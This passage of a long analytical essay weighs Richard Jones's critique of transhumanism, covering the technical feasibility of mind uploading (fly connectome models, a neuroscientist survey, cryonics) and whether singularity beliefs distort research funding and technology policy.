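Jones knows that neuroscientists write equations at this level. His better objection is that the equations' parameters differ from one synapse to the next and change as the brain learns, and nobody can measure them all in a living brain. A faster computer would not help measure them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers can now record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, but that nobody has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once. For large brains, they think researchers will have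 to infer what the neurons do from their structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson assumes that uploading will be possible in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which describes a society where copies of scanned brains, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Jones repeated his argument about the abstraction layer in a review of the book. Hanson replied in *Age of Em Criticism* that Jones apparently trusted only physics to describe situations outside current experience. Jones complained on Twitter that this was an argument from authority and that he had written more than 4,000 words of technical argument. Hanson then went through that technical argument in *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on his blog Overcoming Bias.

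Hanson first objects that evolution does design things, and that its designs use modules and abstraction. Bodies have separate organs, one main type of muscle that serves many purposes, and one main system for fast signals. The genetic code is a better example. It is digital, no one designed it, and a biologist can read the order of a protein's amino acids from the DNA without any physics. So the lack of a designer does not rule out a digital layer, though it doesn't guarantee one either. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues use the same comparison to point out that neuroscientists agree that synapses matter to memory, but have not agreed on which feature of them, if any, corresponds to a "word" of DNA.

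Hanson cites programmable chips, which engineers can rewire after manufacture, as an example of hardware that changes as it computes. These chips switch between arrangements their designers planned, so they are only partly comparable to a growing synapse, but they show that hardware can be rewired and still have an abstraction layer.

Hanson mainly argues that a signal-processing device must keep its signals separate from everything else going on inside it, such as heat and stray chemistry, or it would not work. Copying the device would therefore require only the few variables that carry the signal and the rule by which each part turns its inputs into outputs. As evidence, he cites the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears, implants that replace part of the inner ear without modelling its molecules. He adds that Jones's argument would apply equally to bones, muscles and lungs, which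 engineers understand well enough without molecular detail.

These examples are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. An implant sends a crude signal that a living brain learns to interpret, and a replacement ear or lung only has to work. An upload has to reproduce a particular person, whose memories consist of differences between their brain and other people's. Hanson gives good reason to think that most molecular detail is irrelevant, but he can't say which details matter. He also writes that most people who believe in ems expect the scan to need "substantial chemical" resolution, so he and Jones agree that a wiring diagram is not enough. Sandberg, who is much more sympathetic to the idea, complained in aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em* that Hanson had spent too little effort showing that emulation is plausible.

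Prisco replies that if a mind can run only on a material with certain properties, engineers will have to make such a material. This would avoid the problem of computing power, because a machine built from suitable molecules would not have to simulate them, but someone would still have to measure how the original brain was arranged. Prisco agrees with Jones that uploading is unlikely to come in time for people alive now.

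### A random brain

Jones doubts whether uploading is possible even in principle, mostly because the brain's workings are partly random. Brownian motion, which would hamper a nanobot, helps drive the changes of shape by which the brain's proteins compute. Hanson answers that randomness is easy to simulate, and Jones agrees that a programmer would use a random number generator. But Jones suspects that the randomness ultimately comes from quantum fluctuations, through the van der Waals forces between molecules.

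He connects this with a speculative essay in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that some quantum states, which he calls "freebits", have survived undisturbed since the beginning of the universe. Nobody could copy them or even assign odds to their effects. If they influence the opening of ion channels, some human decisions may be unpredictable in a way that no simulation could reproduce. Jones draws this conclusion "only very tentatively", which seems right because it depends on two unproven ideas. One of his readers objected that, even if both were true, the argument would only show that uploading needs the right kind of material.

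Jones's definition also has a problem. Suppose a woman in a certain situation would choose tea 70% of the time and coffee 30%, purely at random. A perfect simulation of her would do the same, and would match her actual choice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), as would an exact physical duplicate. If the brain is as random as Jones says, a simulation that "accurately predicted" her behaviour would have to match her choices more often than the duplicate did. A fairer test is whether the simulation makes each choice as often as she would, and ordinary random numbers are good enough for that unless something like freebits exists.

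In another respect the definition is too easy to meet, because it covers only behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. They reserve the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original because the same causes operate inside it.

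### Tests on flies

The best evidence on how much detail a simulation needs comes from the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly connectome to build a model of more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. An earlier project had predicted which neurons excite their neighbours and which inhibit them, so the team had only one number to adjust, the overall strength of a synapse. They set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 hertz drove a feeding neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate.

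The team then compared the model with experiments on real flies, in which researchers had recorded neurons, silenced them or switched them on with light. Of the model's 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct. The model does not simulate the movement of molecules, and it leaves out the direct electrical links between neurons and most of the chemicals that change how neurons respond. Its neurons are also silent until something stimulates them.

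Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model that is relevant to Jones's point about parameters. It simulates about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. The researchers fixed the model's wiring to match the connectome, gave all neurons of the same type the same properties rather than measuring each synapse, and trained the model to detect motion in film clips. The simulated cells then reproduced responses that biologists had already found in real ones, such as a preference for movement in one direction.

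Both results favour Hanson, since a lot of molecular detail turned out not to matter. But every healthy fly can feed, groom and detect motion. Neither model had to reproduce what one particular fly had learned, and Jones expects the molecules to matter most in learning. The worm is also a reason for caution. Scientists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and on its website the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* acknowledges the critics' complaint that there is still no convincing digital worm, although models now reproduce some of its behaviour.

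In *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, Eon Systems still markets the fly model as "the first digital animal" and claims to have brought a fly's brain back. The company lists Hanson and Sandberg as advisers. Carboncopies, a foundation that itself promotes brain emulation, has published a post titled *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

### Where memories are, and whether they keep

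In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists where the brain stores long-term memories. Of these, 33 had published on the physical traces of memory, and the other 279 came from the author lists of a computational neuroscience conference. Only 12% of the people invited from the first group and 7% from the second replied, and one of the survey's authors works for a foundation that promotes brain preservation, so the results are a rough guide at best.

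Asked whether memory lies mainly in connections and synaptic strengths "rather than in molecular or subcellular details", 70.5% agreed. That is close to the opposite of Jones's view. Yet most respondents also thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would mean identifying and locating at least some individual molecules. The two answers are compatible if molecules are how one finds out the strength of a synapse. Only 15% thought it would also require measurements of chemical and electrical gradients, one of the things Jones says a dead brain lacks. Opinion is not proof, of course. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, found that most studies supported a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence was still missing. (This Jones is Owen Jones, of the University of Otago.)

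The survey also bears on cryonics, the practice of storing people at very low temperature after death in the hope that later technology can revive or upload them. If cryonics worked, the time needed to develop uploading would matter much less. Jones accepts that brain tissue in a glassy state at −192 °C would stay unchanged indefinitely, but he thinks damage occurs between death and the final temperature, and that it is worst at the molecular level. He also wonders why a future society would go to the trouble of reviving these people.

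The respondents considered a newer method, which fixes the brain with chemicals before cooling it. Their median estimate was 40% that a brain preserved this way could in theory yield an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories, and 62% if researchers had also recorded from the animal's cells while it was alive. On the easier question of recovering at least some memories, the median was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents gave an answer near the median. All these estimates assume ideal preservation in a laboratory. When people die in the ordinary way, their brains usually go without blood flow for some time before preservation and start to deteriorate.

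The median respondent expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125, with a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, is more optimistic, estimating three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish and "a few decades" for a human. Someone aged 25 today will be 74 in 2075. By the survey's figures, they have roughly a one in ten chance of living to see the first human emulation, and a smaller chance of being the person emulated. Jones's prediction for people now alive is probably correct, but he should have been a little more tentative about it, as he was about whether uploading is possible in principle.

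## Whether belief in the singularity distorts technology policy

In *Transhumanism*, the 2016 post that announced the ebook, Jones calls the movement "technically wrong, ideologically suspect, and damaging to the way we talk about technology". A forecast's accuracy doesn't determine whether it does harm, so the charges about ideology and damage need their own evidence. Jones supports them with a history of transhumanist ideas, an accusation of technological determinism (the belief that technology develops along a fixed course regardless of political and economic choices) and a claim that hype misdirects research money.

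### Cosmists and Marxists

The history comes from "Transhumanism has never been modern", a Soft Machines post that Prisco (2015) quotes at length in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*. Part of it concerns left-wing British scientists between the world wars. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word "transhumanism". In 1929 J.D. Bernal, a Marxist scientist raised Catholic, published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, in which people improve themselves until they become clouds of atoms that communicate by radiation, and perhaps end as pure light. Jones thinks Marxism supplied the aim of changing human nature by material means, and he quotes Leon Trotsky's 1923 prediction that humanity would subject itself to artificial selection after the revolution.

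The Russian ideas are older. Nikolai Fyodorov, a 19th-century religious philosopher, taught that God expects people to raise their own dead. They would learn to direct every molecule and atom, reassemble the bodies of their ancestors and settle the resurrected generations on other worlds. His philosophy, cosmism, influenced the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, though The Space Review notes some controversy over how much. Jones suggests that the medieval abbot Joachim of Fiore, who prophesied an age of the Holy Spirit, was a forerunner of both the Russians and the British.

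Prisco accepts this ancestry. He has long considered transhumanism essentially religious, though he admits that few transhumanists agree. Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, finds that transhumanists usually trace their movement to the Enlightenment instead. The two accounts are compatible, since a movement can have more than one source.

Jones's history does help explain why transhumanists tend to hold several hopes together. Fyodorov combined control over atoms, the defeat of death and the settlement of space long before anyone had a technical reason to connect them. If the hopes came first, people would probably hold them whatever the state of technology, so believers' confidence would be poor evidence that the technology is coming. In his post on uploading, Jones blames such confidence "above all" on wishful thinking about death.

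A forecast's origins can't show that it is false. Tsiolkovsky's enthusiasm for space owed something to Fyodorov's plan for housing the resurrected, yet his rocket equation is correct. Suspicious origins are a reason to check the technical evidence, which Jones did, and his arguments about nanobots and brains don't depend on where the ideas came from.

The movement's ancestry also doesn't determine its politics. The Conversation's *Russian cosmism* describes the Izborsky Club, a group of Russian nationalists who want an authoritarian state and a collectivist economy. They use cosmism to oppose transhumanism, which they associate with Silicon Valley libertarians.

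### Plans and predictions

"Technologies don't develop themselves", Jones writes in the ebook, and he explains what he means in a 2015 post, *Does transhumanism matter?* His objection to treating all technological progress as one quantity applies here too, because people's choices help decide which technologies advance and which stagnate. He mentions Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* and objects that only people want things. He also thinks the mistake does harm, because fast progress in computing makes people complacent about medicine and sustainable energy, which urgently need a push.

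Prisco replies that he and like-minded transhumanists make plans, not predictions. When they say that something "will" happen, they are stating an intention. David Wood, another transhumanist, commented on Jones's history that determinist transhumanism is vocal but is neither the only nor the dominant kind. Wood's own writing supports this. On his blog, dw2blog, he expects advanced AI to help bring "sustainable superabundance" only "provided we act wisely", and compares the task to finding a safe place to cross a dangerous river.

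Other transhumanists do fit Jones's description. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the roboticist Hans Moravec's keynote speech at an important early conference in 1994 was about how robots would inevitably supersede humans. Thomas reports that many singularitarians still think it inevitable that AI will far outstrip human intelligence. Prisco's reading of "will" makes sense in "we will cure ageing" but is hard to apply to "the singularity will arrive in 2045".

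Kurzweil's reasons for trusting his dates make him a determinist. Giving dates would not be enough, since demographers forecast the population of 2045 while knowing that a war or a change in immigration law would alter it. But Kurzweil presents technology as a continuation of evolution, in six epochs that follow one another, and he likes to point out that computing power stayed on its curve through two world wars and the Great Depression. A review from the transhumanist magazine h+, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *Book Review* reprints, describes his theory as one of "inevitable technological evolution" and compares it to Kelly's. Jones's charge of determinism is therefore fair to Kurzweil (who, as Thomas notes, rejects the label "transhumanist") but not to Prisco and Wood.

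Kelly has a serious argument for something close to determinism. On his blog, The Technium, he points out that large systems gain momentum. The United States had settled its electrical voltages and frequencies by 1900 and has kept them since. Momentum explains why old technologies are hard to redirect, but it also shows how much early choices matter. Europe chose a different frequency and has been equally unable to change it. If Kelly is right about momentum, the best time to argue about a technology is when it is new.

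The record since 2005 supports Jones's view that technologies progress unevenly. Jones recalls in *The slow road to digital matter* that Kurzweil expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025, a few years before superhuman AI. AI has since advanced much further than molecular nanotechnology.

Jones's explanation for the delay, however, has little to do with human choices. Supporters of molecular nanotechnology blame politics, saying that a conservative scientific establishment blocked their work. Jones answers that young scientists make their names by proving Nobel laureates wrong, and that quarrels in America did not bind anyone elsewhere. If the technology were easy, he asks, why hasn't China built it? That is a good question, but he assumes that someone will build any technology that is easy enough, whoever opposes it, which makes his own reasoning mildly determinist.

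### The economy of promises

Jones's practical charge goes back to "The Economy of Promises", a 2008 essay in Nature Nanotechnology that he reposted on Soft Machines. It begins with a plan in which the US National Cancer Institute promised to use nanotechnology to help meet a "Challenge Goal" of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. Jones found that the plan never says nanotechnology will cure cancer by then, but he objected that a careless reader would easily think it does. The goal was not met, and nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015.

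Jones thinks scientists share the blame for such exaggeration, though they like to attribute it to transhumanists and salesmen. A researcher writes a cautious paper, the university's press office removes the caution, and a remote possibility becomes something the work "could" soon deliver. Many researchers go along with this, and the experts who comment in the media are often those most willing to promise dramatic results. Even ethicists contribute. Jones cites the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who argued that debating the social effects of a far-fetched technology makes it seem more credible, because people skip the question of whether anyone can build it.

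The problem is worst in grant applications. Funding agencies want economic impact, so applicants promise it. They may doubt that their own project will change the world, but they reassure themselves that science as a whole does. This reasoning is partly right, because if each of 100 projects has a 2% chance of a breakthrough, the chance of at least one is about 87%. But if all 100 applicants promise a breakthrough, the agency can't use their promises to choose between them, and the public will remember the promises that fail. Jones's example of a failed promise is that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter".

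The essay gives transhumanists a fairly small part in encouraging exaggeration, since press offices and funding rules would encourage it even if nobody had heard of the singularity. In the ebook, Jones makes the more specific accusation that ideas such as uploading may be "distorting scientific priorities". He expects computational neuroscience to produce fascinating results, but questions whether it should receive so much support compared with experimental work on the causes of neurodegenerative diseases, such as most forms of dementia.

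To prove a diversion of funds, Jones would have to show both that transhumanist hopes attracted the money and that dementia research received less because of it. The best candidate is the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. Its founder, Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists protested that the project was too narrow. An extravagant promise clearly attracted money here, but Markram offered better medicine and computers, not uploaded minds, so transhumanism's role is doubtful.

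American spending gives the accusation even less support. The National Institutes of Health spent roughly $600 million on Alzheimer's disease and related dementias in 2015, and more than $3 billion a year by the early 2020s. Its BRAIN Initiative, which funds new ways to map and record brains, has never received more than about $700 million in a year. These totals can't show what dementia research would have received without talk of uploading, but it plainly still received substantial funding.

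Coenen (2014) argues that transhumanist ideology shaped how people discussed nanotechnology, but it seems to have had little effect on which research was funded. As Freitas and Merkle complained, hardly any of the money went into diamond machines. Transhumanist visions may have helped persuade governments to fund nanotechnology, but the funding went to ordinary laboratories.

Prisco objects to the word "distorting". He says that every opinion about research influences priorities, and that the right of citizens to exert such influence "is called democracy". He wants a modest amount of public money for speculative research because "scouts don't cost too much" and sometimes find something useful, but he does not want such research to take a disproportionate share from more urgent needs.

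That is a reasonable budget, and Jones could probably accept it, but it doesn't fully answer his complaint. Prisco defends the right to argue for uploading research, which Jones never disputes. Jones is worried about people who support a programme because someone has misled them about what it can deliver, and democracy works badly when voters have false information. Prisco's answer also applies only to public money, since a billionaire can fund a private laboratory without voters' approval.

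### Carrico and the flattery of power

By 2015 Jones feared that his technical criticism had made little impression. Many scientifically trained readers thought transhumanism mostly harmless, and perhaps useful publicity for science. Jones found a reason to take it more seriously in the work of Dale Carrico, a rhetorician and former transhumanist. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, Carrico (2013) distinguishes progress, which people achieve through political struggle towards openly stated ends, from "destiny", which seems to arrive by itself. He argues that transhumanists merely exaggerate what consultants and think-tanks already say about the future, and that their talk of destiny hides political choices.

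Jones adds that anyone can make a good living by telling rich people that they deserve their wealth and will have more of it, perhaps for ever. He writes that one could argue transhumanism is "the state religion of Californian techno-neoliberalism" and exists to justify the people in charge. The University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* summarises a similar view from two of the university's scholars, who say that a few interests have too much power over technological choices and that it suits them if the results look inevitable.

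A reader named Jack objected that transhumanism is too varied for this criticism, since Kurzweil has little in common with careful thinkers such as Bostrom and Hanson. Jones replied that the movement gladly accepts the publicity Kurzweil brings, and that he could not remember many prominent transhumanists repudiating Kurzweil. Prisco thinks Jones and Carrico consider only one side of the issue. He says the powerful try to exploit every new technology, while other people use the same technologies to take power back. Transhumanism also has an organised left wing. Thomas describes "techno-progressives", such as the sociologist James Hughes, who want everyone to share in the benefits of human enhancement.

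Like Jones's history, Carrico's argument cannot show that a forecast is wrong, because a forecast that flatters billionaires may still be correct. The argument is stronger as an account of who gains when people stop asking what a technology is for. Bernal raised a related worry in 1929, according to CASTAC's *Social Science, Socialist Scientists, and the Future of Utopias*. He wondered whether humanity would split into "mechanizers", who enhance themselves, and "humanizers", who prefer poetry, dancing and drink.

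Jones is more hopeful than Carrico about progress. He grants that nuclear power left waste, that the internet seems to enable mass surveillance and that productivity gains have come with growing inequality. He concludes that people should have steered these technologies better rather than left them alone. His grandmother grew up in rural North Wales with no electricity and almost no healthcare, and his own life is far better. But his optimism is mostly about the past. He told a commenter that his lifetime had brought less change than hers, and that he mainly hoped things would not get too much worse for his children.

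Carrico (2015), in *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms*, called this his only quibble with Jones's reading. He celebrates useful inventions too, but won't call a change progressive unless the people who bear its burdens and risks also share fairly in its benefits. Suppose a factory poisons one generation and enriches the next. Jones could say that life has improved and that better politics would have avoided the poisoning. Carrico agrees about the politics but would not call the result progress, even if he belonged to the generation that benefited.

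### Becker and Ćirković

The science journalist Adam Becker made a similar case against Silicon Valley in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He calls its creed "the ideology of technological salvation", the belief that every human problem is really a technical one, that the solutions will make enormous profits, and that technology will free people from ageing and death.

In a favourable review on Soft Machines, Jones recalls meeting dot-com millionaires, senior figures from the defence world and the odd congressman among the enthusiasts at a Foresight conference in San Francisco in 2005. Twenty years later, he writes, believers command hundreds of billions of dollars and include a Vice-President, and their beliefs direct "resources on a huge scale". This is much better evidence of influence than anything he had in 2008. It is still hard to say how much of the money depends on the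 belief, because AI companies also have paying customers, and investors can want a share of the profits without expecting a singularity.

Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, attacks Becker's book from the transhumanist side. Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, does not mention Jones, but two of his objections bear on Jones's position. He accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence an impossible fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to stop companies from building it. That is a contradiction if Becker fears the superintelligence itself. Ćirković makes the same accusation against critics who call space settlement both impossible and a waste of resources, but he is wrong there, because money spent on an impossible project is wasted. Jones makes the same kind of complaint about uploading, and he avoids the contradiction more easily than Becker because he doesn't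 claim to have proved uploading impossible.

Ćirković also rejects Becker's claim that humanity's greatest problems are mostly social and need social solutions. He adopts the novelist Ursula Le Guin's definition of technology as "the active human interface with the material world", and argues that social solutions are part of technology too. But under so broad a definition, a better tax system also counts as technology, so "technology will save us" is no longer a reason to favour AI over tax reform. Jones's insistence on talking about particular technologies is more useful here, because each side then has to name the one it wants to fund.

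Ćirković makes a distortion charge of his own, against conservative critics of transhumanism. He believes they created a hostile atmosphere around the turn of the century that arguably still slows the development of important technologies, such as gene editing to make people resistant to AIDS and geoengineering against climate change. Like Jones, he doesn't measure the effect he describes. But if a few hostile intellectuals can delay a technology, its course isn't fixed, and on that point Ćirković is closer to Jones than to Kurzweil.
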